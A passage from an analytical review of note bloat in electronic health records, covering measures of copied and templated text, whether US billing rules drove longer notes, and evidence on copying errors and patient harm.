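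Daily hospital notes should be less affected. Zhang and colleagues' 2017 paper cites evidence that clinicians copy mostly from the most recent note, which for a hospital patient is usually a day old. The collection would therefore include the source note, except for patients who were already in the hospital on New Year's Day.

Penn's overall figure also suggests that much of the rise came early. If the share had climbed in a straight line from 33.0 to 54.2 percent, with equal amounts of text each year, the six-year total would be about 44 percent. To reach 50.1 percent, the years from 2016 to 2019 would have to average about 53 percent, which is almost the 2020 level. Even if the amount of text tripled over the period, they would average about 51 percent. A jump after the first year followed by a much slower rise is what the artifact would produce. (This assumes that the yearly figures cover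 the same notes as the total. Steinkamp and colleagues give them while discussing four common note types, so it is only a rough check.)

The finding that notes grew longer is more reliable, because a note's word count doesn't depend on whether earlier notes were kept. The average length of all four note types increased steadily from 2015 to 2020. But Penn replaced its inpatient EHR with Epic after 2017, which could have changed both the length of hospital notes and how much text they repeated.

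At Penn, the duplicated share was higher in records with more notes and leveled off near 60 percent. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, found a similar pattern at Stanford. Their program removed 47.3 percent of the text from the complete histories of 1,000 patients, but 24 to 31 percent in groups of patients for whom it had a more limited set of notes. They think the longer histories gave the program more chances to find repeated text.

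Rule and colleagues largely avoided the problem by excluding notes that had no earlier note to compare them with. If their collection held nothing from before 2009, the 2009 figure comes only from patients who returned within the year. Those patients may well have more repetitive notes, in which case the true rise was larger than 10.9 points. Redundancy still rose by 0.7 points a year in a model that adjusted for the number of earlier visits and other factors.

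*Call me Dr Ishmael* measured how much text emergency physicians would find if they opened a patient's record. The notes available for the median visit contained 1,735 words in 2006 and 58,662 in 2022. The health system had only just started using its EHR in 2006, so the record was nearly empty. The median number of notes also rose from five to 359, so most of the increase came from notes accumulating, and individual notes need not have grown at all.

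### Typed, copied and templated text

The EHR often logs how words got into a note, which counting repeated words can't show. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* that Epic sorts each character into one of 12 categories by source. Researchers usually combine these into three. Direct text is what the author typed or dictated, copied text is what the author pasted from elsewhere, and templated text is what the software inserted, including imported data such as blood results.

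In the Oregon office notes from 2018, an average of 29.4 percent of the text was typed, 14.7 percent copied and 55.9 percent templated. The logs covered only 2017 and 2018, too short a period to determine whether templates had displaced typing during the decade.

If 58.8 percent of a typical note matched the author's previous note and only 14.7 percent of the text was copied, copying could account for at most about a quarter of the repetition. This estimate is rough because it compares a mean with a median, and the two figures cover different sets of notes. Most of the rest probably came from templates that inserted the same wording at every visit, which can make a doctor's notes very repetitive even without copy and paste.

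Templates suit office visits because the standard parts of the note stay the same, while the patient's situation may have changed since the last visit. In a hospital, most of yesterday's note is still true today, so copying it is more useful.

Hospital studies fit this explanation fairly well. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) examined 23,630 notes from the general medicine service of an academic hospital. The note writers had entered 18 percent of the text by hand and copied 46 percent, and the software had supplied the other 36 percent. An abstract of the same work, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, adds that residents (doctors in specialty training) copied slightly more than medical students or hospitalists (senior doctors who work only in the hospital). Hospitalists wrote the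 shortest notes, about 5,000 characters compared with 6,700 for residents.

Grattan and colleagues studied an intensive care unit at the same Oregon center, which used the same EHR as the office clinics. From 2017 to 2022, residents copied 50 percent of their text and took 34 percent from templates. Their copied share rose from 42 to 56 percent, and the share they entered directly fell from 18 to 9 percent. The median note grew by 21 percent. The attending physicians who supervised them copied only 17 percent of their text and took 57 percent from templates, and their notes were less than a fifth as long. The balance between copying and templates therefore depends on the author's role as well as the setting.

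For office visits, the Oregon pattern seems to be typical of the country. In *Physician Note Composition Patterns and Time on the EHR Across Specialty Types*, Rotenstein, Apathy and colleagues used logs from 2020 and 2021 to group 215,207 US physicians by how they wrote notes. About two in five took more than three quarters of their text from templates, which was the most common style. Physicians who relied mainly on copying wrote the longest notes, averaging 6,775 characters, about twice as long as the notes of those who mostly typed. Many of the heavy copiers were medical specialists, who may have more complicated patients to describe, so copying itself may not have caused the difference.

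Cahoon and colleagues used the words "copied" and "templated" differently, which may be why their results seem to contradict the findings above. They classed 77 percent of the text that their program flagged at Stanford as copied only, and most of the remainder as templated. Their program searches for passages of at least 50 characters and treats a passage as copied if it appears more than once in a patient's record, or if the EHR lists an earlier note as its source. A medication list that the software imports at every visit is templated text in the Oregon logs but can count as copied text at Stanford. Short template lines such as "Skin: no rash" may not count at all.

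Results from another part of the Stanford study are much closer to Oregon's. Two physicians classified randomly chosen passages from the notes. One judged 72 percent of the characters to be template wording or imported data, and the other 57 percent. They attributed between 15 and 24 percent to the note's author and could not tell where the rest came from.

### Paraphrase and useful repetition

Alignment and ten-word matching both compare words, so both miss repetition that has been reworded, such as "quit smoking ten years ago" and "stopped about a decade back." Steinkamp and colleagues say their figure is probably an underestimate for this reason. A doctor who rewrites the same summary at every visit would look more original than one who copies it, although the next reader would learn no more from the rewritten version.

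Paraphrased repetition is hard to detect. In the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues added a medical thesaurus to their best measure to match synonyms, but its correlation with the physicians' ratings did not improve. In *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) tried a neural network that represents words by their meaning in context. They compared successive notes of the same type from the same hospital stay, in a US intensive care dataset and at a London hospital. Average overlap ranged from about 43 to 65 percent across their word-based and meaning-based measures.

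People also disagree about what counts as new. For their 2017 study, Zhang and colleagues had four medical students mark the clinically relevant new information in hospital notes. The students agreed on 68 percent of sentences, even after a practice round and a discussion of the guidelines. A resident settled the disagreements, and the researchers used the result to test a program that identifies sentences with nothing new. In the notes of 500 transplant patients, the program labeled 61 percent of sentences in outpatient notes and 68 percent in hospital notes as having nothing new. These sentences include headers and signature lines, which raises both figures.

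Repeated text can still be useful. As Searle and colleagues point out, a repeated finding may confirm that nothing has changed, and "no chest pain" means something different on the fourth day after a heart attack than it did on the third. A word count can't distinguish a finding that someone rechecked from a default phrase that nobody checked.

Cahoon and colleagues tested how much information is lost when repeated text is removed from notes. They asked a language model to find facts such as a patient's other illnesses, both in the original notes and in versions without repeats and template wording. Its accuracy was nearly the same on both, but lower when they instead removed random passages of the same total length. Most of the deleted text was therefore unnecessary for finding these facts. But the program that removed the text kept the first copy of everything it classed as copied, so the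 test can't show whether a doctor would need the later repeats as confirmation.

### Why these studies do not identify a cause

The Medicare guidelines were essentially the same in 2018 as in 2009, so they can't explain the growth in Oregon by themselves. If templates made it easier each year to add documented elements, a constant payment could still have produced longer notes. But notes would also have grown if there was more data to import or if doctors were increasingly worried about lawsuits, and the trend in length can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

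To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare clinicians who use the same software under different payment rules, or the same clinicians before and after a change in the rules. None of the studies of note text described here makes either comparison. Rule and colleagues say that their design cannot support claims about causes. The notes they studied were longer at higher billing levels, but a harder case can lead to both a longer note and a higher bill.

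Counting words separately for each part of the note would also help. The rules paid for items of history and examination, so if billing drove the growth, those parts should have lengthened more than the plan. Grattan and colleagues come closest with a manual review of 173 resident notes from 2022. They found copied text in every assessment and plan, but in only 76 percent of the physical examinations. The guidelines set no item count for the plan, so the residents probably also had other reasons for copying. The review does not show how much each part had grown.

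Repetition is also common where Medicare's billing levels don't apply. Searle and colleagues trained a language model further on each hospital's notes, then measured how well it predicted the next word or part of a word. The more predictable the text, the fewer bits of information each piece contains. Their figures work out at about 4.9 bits for ordinary web text, 3.3 for London notes about stroke patients, and 2.4 for American intensive care notes about stroke patients. Billing might explain part of the difference between the London and American notes, but intensive care notes in any country contain long runs of routine measurements.

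## Evidence on whether billing caused the growth

Some hospitals outside the United States use the same EHR software as American ones but have never had to follow Medicare's guidelines. If the guidelines lengthened notes, American notes should be longer than foreign notes written in the same software. Lance Downing, David Bates and Christopher Longhurst, three physicians who had helped launch EHRs in American and foreign hospitals, argued in a 2018 editorial that American notes are longer. *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note taking* (White, 2018) reports their main figure, from Epic, that American notes were on average four times as long as notes in other countries. The editorial describes foreign notes as "containing only essential clinical information" and attributes much of the difference to text written for compliance and payment.

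White does not say which countries or kinds of note the figure covers. In 2021, A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues published a more detailed comparison using Epic's logs from 371 health systems, 348 of them American, for the first eight months of 2019. The table gives the average minutes per day that outpatient clinicians spent in the EHR. Its figures come from the abstract, as reproduced in PNHP's *The Financialization of US Health Care Is Responsible for the EHR Burden*.

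| Activity | United States | Other countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 1.3 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.75 | 2.2 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Reviewing records | 17.6 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| All EHR use | 90.2 | 59.1 | 1.5 |

Notes account for about 10 of the 31 extra minutes, while orders and messages account for more than 18. American clinicians received 33.8 messages a day, compared with 12.8 elsewhere, according to ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians. Medicare's guidelines had nothing to do with messages, so something else about American practice must also add to the work.

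It may seem odd that notes four times as long took only a third more time, but software produced much of the extra text. Automated text made up 77.5 percent of American notes and 60.8 percent of foreign ones. A foreign note of 100 words would then have about 61 automated words and 39 manual ones, and an American note of 400 words would have 310 and 90. On these figures, 83 percent of the extra words are automated. (This is rough, because the lengths and the percentages come from different comparisons.)

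The countries differ in more than billing. American doctors work under different malpractice law, report quality measures to several insurers and may have less help with clerical work. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for each organization's type, structure, size and daily number of patients, but these adjustments don't account for such differences. They also put Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania in one group, although Canada pays many of its doctors by the visit, much as Medicare does.

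PNHP, which campaigns for a single public insurer, takes the results as clear evidence that the American payment system causes much of the burden. That may be true, but the study did not measure how each country pays its doctors. The American payment system also involves much more than counting body systems. Comparing the foreign health systems with each other by how they pay doctors would be more informative.

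### Billing levels and start dates in Oregon

Comparing notes within one medical center removes the differences between countries. Rule and colleagues modeled the length of the Oregon notes using the year, the billing level, the number of earlier visits, whether the patient was new, when the author had joined, and whether the author was still in training. With the other factors held constant, level 4 notes were 27.9 percent longer than level 3 notes.

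Padding could produce this result, but so could ordinary care. A patient with heart failure, failing kidneys and a bad reaction to a new drug needs more questions, a longer examination and harder decisions than a patient with well-controlled blood pressure. An honest doctor writes more about the sicker patient's visit and bills a higher level for it. The model had no direct measure of how sick the patients were, so its results don't distinguish this doctor from one who padded the note of a simple visit.

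The redundancy figures somewhat support the innocent explanation. Level 4 notes were 1.9 percentage points less repetitive than level 3 notes. If doctors had reached level 4 mainly by adding template text or copying from the last visit, level 4 notes should have been more repetitive. The difference is small, though, and level 3 notes may contain just as much standard wording.

The size of the gap, 140 words, is harder to interpret. Under the 1997 guidelines, a note about a cold needed 11 more elements for level 4 than for level 3. If each element took as many words as in the longer invented cold note, those 11 would add only about 40 words. Sicker patients could account for the rest, but so could a template that documents far more elements than level 4 required.

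Notes also grew within each billing level, by 2.4 percent a year with the other factors held constant, which compounds to about 24 percent over nine years. Medicare paid no more for a long level 4 note than for a short one, so this growth brought in no extra money per visit. It may have protected payments doctors were already getting. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Improper Payments for Evaluation and Management Services Cost Medicare Billions in 2010* reports that CMS found most improper payments resulted from coding errors and insufficient documentation. A doctor who knows this has a reason to keep adding text after the note has enough to support its billing level.

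Notes were also 1.8 percent longer for each year later that a clinician had started using the center's EHR. Rule and colleagues calculate that, of two similar clinicians writing in the same year, one who started in 2018 would write notes 26 percent longer than one who started in 2005. Both would be working under the same payment rules, with the same software and in the same state, so none of those can explain the difference by itself.

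Newcomers may receive the department's latest template while older colleagues keep their own. If that template was designed around billing, payment could still have caused the difference. Rule and colleagues call the causes unclear.

### The drift towards higher levels

Doctors billed at higher levels over time, as one would expect if recording more elements often raised payment. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Coding Trends of Medicare Evaluation and Management Services* (2012) compares Medicare claims from 2001 and 2010 and finds a shift to higher levels in all 15 types of visit it examined. For office visits by established patients, the share billed at level 4 rose by 15 percentage points and the share at level 5 by two. American Medical News (2012) reports that the lower three levels still made up nearly 60 percent of these visits in 2010, so the top two levels rose from roughly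 a quarter of visits to just over 40 percent. In emergency departments, the share of visits billed at the top level rose from 27 to 48 percent.

The shift toward higher billing levels began well before the 2009 subsidy for electronic health records (EHRs). Between 2001 and 2005, family physicians cut the share of established-patient visits that they billed at level 2 from about 14 to 7 percent and increased their use of level 4 by about 60 percent. The American Academy of Family Physicians suggests that EHRs and templates may have contributed, but most practices still kept paper records in those years, so software can't fully explain the shift.

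Billing levels would also rise if patients were sicker, or if doctors who had billed too low out of caution learned the rules. The inspector general did not judge whether the higher bills were appropriate, but it examined 1,669 physicians who had billed the top two levels at least 95 percent of the time in 2010. Their patients had similar diagnoses to other physicians' patients and were slightly younger, with an average age of 70 rather than 72.

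Illness is therefore a less convincing explanation for this group, although a diagnosis such as hypertension covers both mild and severe cases. But the group made up less than 0.4 percent of physicians and received about 0.3 percent of Medicare's spending on E/M visits, so its habits are weak evidence of how other physicians behave.

Even if padding caused the entire national shift in billing levels, that shift could explain only a little of the growth in note length. If Oregon had also seen a 15-point shift from level 3 to level 4, and padding accounted for the entire 27.9 percent difference in length, the average note would have grown by about 4 percent (0.15 × 27.9). But the median note grew by 60 percent. If billing caused most of the growth, it must have lengthened notes at every level, for example through shared templates or fear of audits.

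### What surgeons say about their templates

Researchers have to ask people why they added a line to a note, because word counts and billing claims can't show the reason. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* is based on about 100 hours of observation and 15 interviews at one teaching hospital, from September 2024 to February 2025. One attending surgeon defined a good note as one that meets billing requirements, "no more, no less!"

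The most direct evidence that someone lengthened notes because of billing comes from the surgeon who built the department's templates to meet every requirement. The account also shows how one person's reading of the rules can affect everyone's notes, since a resident who opens the template gets the separate skin examination without thinking about payment.

Templates and beliefs can apparently persist after the billing rule that produced them ends. Medicare stopped counting examination items for hospital visits in January 2023, more than a year and a half before the fieldwork began. The surgeon may have built the templates before that change, but they were still in use. Some clinicians also wrongly believed that billing required them to organize certain notes by body system.

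The complaint about the hospital's coders concerned the extent and depth of each debridement, an operation to remove dead or infected tissue. Billing codes for debridement do depend on depth and area, so the coders may well have been right. These codes also cover procedures, not E/M visits. The example still shows how the pressure reached the surgeon, through repeated inbox messages.

The researchers asked surgeons directly about the sources of overdocumentation, and people who dislike paperwork may be quick to blame billing. Other complaints in the interviews were unrelated to payment. One resident had copied forward a note that still listed a feeding tube the patient no longer had, and said checking and editing the text every day was tedious.

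Surveys reach more people but often address a question other than why notes grew. In *Association of Electronic Health Record Design and Use Factors With Clinician Stress*, Kroth, Morioka-Douglas and colleagues (2019) surveyed 282 outpatient clinicians at three institutions to find out which EHR features are associated with stress and burnout. Clinicians can be right about what makes their work unpleasant without knowing what made notes longer over a decade.

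### Lawsuits, the subsidy and quality reporting

Fear of lawsuits gives doctors a good reason to record negative findings, and a default line saying the legs are normal takes almost no effort to include. Liability seems to change how doctors practice. Courtemanche reviewed research on malpractice reform and reports that most of the evidence links caps on non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, to lower malpractice risk and less use of most kinds of care. Since malpractice law differs between countries, it could also help explain why American notes are longer.

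Comparisons between states count against malpractice risk as an explanation for longer notes. In Epic's logs from 351 US health systems in 2019, clinicians in the quarter of states with the highest malpractice payouts generally spent no more time on documentation than clinicians elsewhere. In the specialties with the highest malpractice risk, they spent just under three minutes more a day.

But these logs measure time, and default text takes hardly any time to add. Doctors may also be about equally afraid of malpractice suits everywhere, since most do not pay damages themselves and some don't know how their state compares. A fear shared across the country could make all American notes long without showing up in a comparison of states. But it could explain the growth only if it had increased or if templates had made it easier to act on.

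The main evidence that the 2009 subsidy lengthened notes is that they grew in the years when it was helping EHRs spread. To collect the subsidy, doctors had to record items such as smoking status and medication lists electronically, even if they already had an EHR. The Oregon center already had its EHR, so the subsidy could have had much direct effect on its notes only through these requirements.

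Of the possible causes, quality reporting best fits the timing of the growth in notes. Its demands grew between 2009 and 2018, while the billing guidelines hardly changed. Insurers increasingly tied payment to measures such as whether a doctor had screened patients for depression, and in 2017 Medicare began to score doctors partly on such measures and adjust their pay. But clinicians enter much of this information in separate fields, and none of the note studies counted how many words it added to the text. If quality reporting turned out to be the main cause, the 1995 and 1997 guidelines would look less important, but payment for recorded items would still be the cause.

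### Sicker patients and training

Patients who live longer with more illnesses and more drugs need longer notes, and each new illness can add a line to every later note. Sicker patients could therefore explain both the growth in length and the drift in billing levels. They explain the difference between newer and older staff less well, because clinicians who joined in 2018 would need to have much sicker patients than similar colleagues in the same year. It would also be surprising if illness made American notes four times as long as foreign ones. Still, Rule and colleagues could adjust only for billing level and the number of earlier visits, and level 4 covers a wide range of patients.

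Training habits fit the differences between staff better than billing incentives do. Residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty) wrote notes 26.3 percent longer than other authors, even though their own pay does not depend on the billing level. Their notes were also 7 percentage points less repetitive. If a fully trained doctor's note had 100 words and the typical 2018 redundancy of 58.8 percent, about 41 words would be new, compared with about 61 of the 126 words in a trainee's note. This looks more like inexperienced doctors writing down everything they learn than padding from a template, although their supervisors may also want enough text to support a bill.

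Experiments with templates provide some of the best evidence that habits and design matter. Rule and colleagues describe a multicenter study in which internal medicine residents wrote shorter, better notes and finished them sooner after getting a standardized template and some teaching on good documentation. Two single-center studies of pediatric templates had similar results. None of this required a change in the payment rules, so at least some of the earlier text was unnecessary for billing, whatever had led people to include it.

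### A new document for every visit

Steinkamp and colleagues blame the way EHRs organize information. The software requires a separate document for each visit and usually for each author, as paper charts did. If a patient's history of heart disease is still accurate and important, the doctor has to copy it into today's note or leave it in an old one that few people will open, because there is no shared page to update. Doctors then have a reason to copy even if payment doesn't depend on it.

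Hospital rules can make note bloat worse. At the two Seattle-area hospitals described in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, the bylaws require daily progress notes, and the template automatically imports medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results.

The pattern of duplication at Penn fits this explanation well. Nurses and therapists also duplicated text, although Medicare's billing levels for doctors did not set their pay. Most of the text in nurses' plan-of-care notes, which staff have to update at least once a day, was duplicated. Surgeons' operative notes, which describe a single event, had much less duplication, even though surgeons need them to get paid. How often someone has to write about the same facts seems to predict duplication better than whether the note supports a bill.

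Steinkamp and colleagues also show what doctors would lose if they stopped copying. Telephone notes repeated little but contained only 42 new words on average, so a reader would have to open about 12 of them to find 500 new words. A single admission note contained 798. A ban on copying could leave the next doctor with shorter notes and more of them to search. (The paper's listed affiliations include two companies, River Records and TrekIT Health, and firms that sell alternatives to separate notes could gain from this argument.)

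This explains repetition better than billing does, but it doesn't fully explain why notes grew, because paper charts also had a new entry for every visit. Steinkamp and colleagues offer a partial answer by describing a vicious cycle in which a longer record is harder to search, so doctors copy more into the latest note, which makes the record longer still. But foreign hospitals that use Epic should have the same cycle, and their notes are much shorter.

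### Observations that separate the explanations

Several of the most commonly cited findings can't show whether billing caused the growth. Notes are longer at higher billing levels, billing has shifted towards those levels, and notes have grown longer overall, but each finding is compatible with billing incentives, sicker patients or more thorough documentation for legal reasons. The observations in the table are more useful because each is hard to reconcile with at least one of these explanations.

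| Observation | Fits | Hard to explain by |
|---|---|---|
| American notes are longer than foreign notes in the same software | Billing, lawsuits, quality reporting | A new document for every visit |
| Newer staff write longer notes than older staff in the same year | Training, newer templates | Sicker patients, or payment rules alone |
| Nurses and therapists also repeat text | A new document for every visit | Billing levels |
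| Oregon notes grew long after the EHR arrived | Quality reporting, spreading templates, sicker patients | The switch from paper |
| Residents' notes shrank after a template change | Training, template design | Billing rules that leave no choice |

No single explanation fits every row. Billing probably shaped the templates, since a person who built one says so, and it could plausibly explain part of the gap between countries. The evidence that billing drove the growth after 2009 is weaker. Notes grew even within a billing level, and the payment rules did not change, so they could have driven the growth only in combination with something else, most likely the spread of templates.

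The 2021 and 2023 reforms come closer to testing whether billing caused the growth, because they ended the counting of documented elements but left malpractice law and health record software largely unchanged. Epic Research found that the average note still got longer after the 2021 reform.

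## Effects on the people who read notes and on patients

Longer notes could slow down readers, spread mistakes from one note to the next, and harm patients. The evidence for these claims varies a lot. Researchers find many errors in copied text when they check it against the rest of the record. Experiments on reading are small and mostly test note layout. The evidence of harm to patients comes from case reports and a few studies with serious weaknesses.

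### Finding information in a long note

A direct test would give doctors the same patient's record in a long and a short version, ask them the same questions, and compare their speed and accuracy. Belden, Koopman and colleagues did something close to this in *Dynamic Electronic Health Record Note Prototype*. Sixteen primary care physicians looked for information about patients with chronic diseases in four versions of an office note, in random order. One was a conventional note, with the history first and the assessment and plan last. In the others, the designers moved the assessment and plan to the top, and they also collapsed or played down some of the less useful text. *Seeing more by showing less in physician notes* (2017), an account of the experiment, reports that the new designs had advantages.

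The experiment changed the order of the note as well as the amount of text displayed, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from displaying less. Readers could also still open the collapsed text, which they couldn't have done if the note's author had left it out.

*Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* (2020) provides less direct evidence. In that study, 29 physicians had to identify which hospital patients most urgently needed care. Their mental workload was lower with displays that highlighted clinically meaningful patterns than with displays that left them to search. This suggests that searching a record takes mental effort, but the study did not compare notes of different lengths. Cahoon and colleagues at Stanford compared records with and without repeated text, but they tested a language model rather than human readers.

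Doctors read some parts of a note more carefully than others. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, found that physicians read medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results very quickly, even when these sections were longer than the "impression and plan," where the note's writer gives conclusions and next steps. When the physicians gave a verbal handoff, the spoken summary for a colleague taking over, only 9 percent of its content came from outside the impression and plan.

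Doctors skim, so long notes take less time to read than their word counts suggest. In the small model of billing incentives, readers spend two seconds on every element, but a doctor who skips the blood results spends almost no time on them. Skimming is risky because the skipped part may contain something important. In the invented note, the sore calf appears in the history but not in the plan. A doctor who went straight to the plan would miss it even if someone had deleted the whole review of systems.

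The time a doctor spends reading a section of a note may also be a poor guide to what the doctor takes from it. In an eye-tracking study of seven readers, they went through notes in very different ways, and the time they spent on a section was unrelated to whether they drew on it in their spoken summaries.

Doctors leave many notes unopened. *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* (Chen, Hribar and colleagues, 2021) used EHR logs from 9,775 follow-up visits to a university eye clinic. The ophthalmologists opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6 percent of the notes available. Eye doctors may need less of a patient's general history than other doctors do. The unopened notes may also have been too long or irrelevant, or the latest note may already have repeated what mattered, but the logs don't record the reason.

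Clinicians complain that bloat makes information hard to find. One doctor in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives*, a study of hospital record systems, wrote that copying was replacing clinical reasoning and that relevant notes were hard to find "among the many." Bloat probably slows readers down, but none of these studies measured how much an extra hundred words adds to a doctor's reading time.

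### Errors in copied text

The evidence on errors is more direct. Grattan and colleagues, in their review of intensive care notes, compared copied text with orders, medication records, laboratory results and imaging reports from the 24 hours before the resident finished the note. They found 521 errors, and 149 of the 173 notes contained at least one. One note contained the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had just had two imaging studies to check the position of tubes.

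Of these errors, 61 percent were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. A resident who typed the whole plan could also have left it out. The other 201 errors, slightly more than one per note, were wrong or outdated statements, which are closer to what people usually mean by errors spread through copying.

The review is good evidence that copied text is often wrong, but the reviewer checked only copied text, so the study can't show whether typed or templated text contains fewer errors. The number of errors was not associated with note length. Outdated statements were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The reviewer didn't examine whether the errors affected anyone's care.

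*Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes an error that was copied through a patient's record for years. A 78-year-old man came to an emergency department with chest pain, and his medical history listed "PE." The doctor read this as pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and ordered a scan after ruling out a heart problem. When the doctor explained the scan, the patient said he had never had a clot. The doctor found in older notes that "PE" had first appeared nearly a decade earlier, as an abbreviation for "physical examination." Someone had probably pasted it under the wrong heading, and other doctors had kept copying it. The patient was not harmed, and the doctor added a correction. But Hirschtick points out that the record contained many copies of the mistake and only one correction, so a later doctor could easily copy the mistake again.

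How long such an error survives depends on how often people check what they copy. Suppose each doctor who copies an entry has a probability c of checking it and correcting any mistake. The error then survives n rounds of copying with probability

(1 − c)ⁿ

If one doctor in ten checks, a copied error has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rounds of copying. If half of them check, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Doctors probably check less often than they should. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review, cites a survey of 143 dermatology residents in which 83 percent reported copying another author's history without confirming that it was accurate. The survey doesn't measure how often doctors check, since the same residents may check at other times.

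### Five diagnostic errors

An error in a note doesn't always reach the patient. Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications on copying, mostly from 2010 to early 2015, and found only two that reported a relationship between copying and clinical outcomes. They called the evidence of direct risk to patients "sparse."

One of the two, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), covers primary care visits at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system between October 2006 and September 2007. A computer search flagged visits after which the patient had an unplanned hospital stay or another visit within 14 days. Physicians reviewed flagged records and a sample of others, and found 190 cases in which the doctor had missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis.

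In 14 of those 190 cases (7.4 percent), the doctor had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. The reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the diagnostic error in five of the 14 (35.7 percent).

Tsou and colleagues report the result as 2.6 percent of all the errors (five of 190). With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 6 percent. Cheng, Wu and colleagues, in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, change the figure's meaning by calling it the "diagnosis error rate" due to copying, which sounds as if copying leads to a wrong diagnosis in 2.6 percent of patients.

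Singh and colleagues recorded copying only for visits with an error, so we also can't tell whether it was more common in these visits than in others. Tsou and colleagues cite a study in which 10.8 percent of 239 outpatient notes contained copied material. The two studies may have defined copying differently, but the 7.4 percent that Singh and colleagues found does not look unusually high by comparison.

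Failure to review earlier records contributed to 15.3 percent of the errors, about six times as many as copying mistakes did. Some doctors may have skipped those records because they were bloated, but the visits took place before the growth in note length that Rule and colleagues measured in Oregon.

The other study, by Turchin and colleagues, examined notes about patients with diabetes. Newly worded statements that the doctor had advised the patient on diet or exercise were associated with better blood sugar control, but copied statements were not. Each additional newly worded statement per month was associated with patients reaching their blood sugar target at about four times the rate (a hazard ratio of 4.35).

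This doesn't show that copying harmed the patients. A copied line about diet may mean that no one discussed diet at that visit. If so, the patient missed the advice, and the next doctor got a record falsely showing that it was given. The result also matters for payment, because Medicare's rules treated the note as evidence of the work done.

### A hospital that restricted copying

The study by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to an experiment. To reduce overdocumentation, the Tri-Service General Hospital in Taiwan began restricting copying in July 2016. The software would not save a progress note that was more than 70 percent similar to earlier documents. The table shows how often the hospital's checks found copying and what share of patients returned with the same disease within 14 days of discharge.

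| Period | Prevalence of copying | Readmitted within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016, before the restriction | 35.7% | 3.46% |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% |
| June to September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% |
| September 2017 to December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% |

Readmissions fell by more than half overall, while in-hospital deaths and average length of stay hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that appropriate restrictions can improve the quality of care.

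The timing makes it doubtful that less copying caused the drop in readmissions, because the smaller reduction in copying came with the larger drop. In the first period after the restriction, copying fell by 9.1 percentage points and readmissions by 0.78. In the next period, copying fell by only another 3.8 points, but readmissions fell by 1.82. Copying was also rising again within those few months.

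Other changes in 2017 may have affected the result, such as the hospital's introduction of electronic inpatient medication notes. The study also had no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without the restriction. Grattan and colleagues cite it as showing that a ban on copying reduces readmissions, but the study does not establish this.

### The heparin that nobody ordered

Case reports can show how copying contributes to harm, but not how often. *Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) discusses a 77-year-old woman who entered a teaching hospital with diarrhea and dehydration after chemotherapy. She had had a pulmonary embolism after hip surgery years earlier. The intern who admitted her wrote that she would receive heparin, a drug that helps prevent clots, but never ordered it.

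A different team took over the next day, and its intern pasted the plan into a new note. The team copied that note on four consecutive days, and the resident and the attending physician cosigned it. The patient went home without ever receiving heparin. Two days later she returned, short of breath, with a pulmonary embolism. Staff discovered the omission only then, when they looked closely at the medication record from her first stay.

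The original mistake was the missing heparin order, which could also have happened with paper records. Copying probably made it harder to notice, because every new note gave the doctors another reason to believe that she was receiving the drug. If they had needed to rewrite the plan each day, one of them might have checked. Heparin reduces the risk of clots but doesn't eliminate it, so she might have had the embolism anyway. Hersh recommends software that reminds doctors to order such treatments, but would still let doctors copy verified facts about the past.

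Tsou and colleagues describe other cases with serious outcomes. One doctor copied the same assessment and plan through 12 office visits over two years without diagnosing a patient's heart disease. The patient died of a heart attack, and the doctor was found liable. They also reviewed 12 copying incidents that health care providers reported to a safety organization between 2013 and 2015, and none was serious. Neither set of cases shows how common harm is, because people are more likely to publish a case if it ended badly, and providers may not report most incidents.

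Copying has contributed to harm in some cases, but these studies don't show how often this happens or whether longer notes make such harm more likely.

### Patients who read their own notes

Patients can spot errors that a doctor would miss, as the man with the mistaken "PE" did once someone told him about it. Grattan and colleagues cite studies in which about 20 percent of patients found errors in their own records, although not all of them came from copying.

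For *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (2025), Vanka, Johnston and colleagues held focus groups with 27 people, including eight patients who were used to reading their notes. One patient now brought a list of corrections to appointments, including a description that "doesn't represent who I am." This patient thought each clinician assumed the previous one had checked the history. Another had lost weight but still saw "morbidly obese" in every note, and said that weight was unrelated to the problem being treated.

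A resident in a different group said doctors often copy forward the label "substance use disorder" without details, which can bias the next reader. Such a label can be accurate when a doctor first writes it but misleading five years later.

Notes also helped these patients. The patient who objected to the comments about weight had avoided getting the wrong medicine by reading from a doctor's note to a pharmacist over the phone. The researchers recruited patients who already read their notes, so the study can't show how many patients have such problems. It also can't show whether shorter notes would reduce them, because the groups discussed wording more than length.

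### What copying keeps visible

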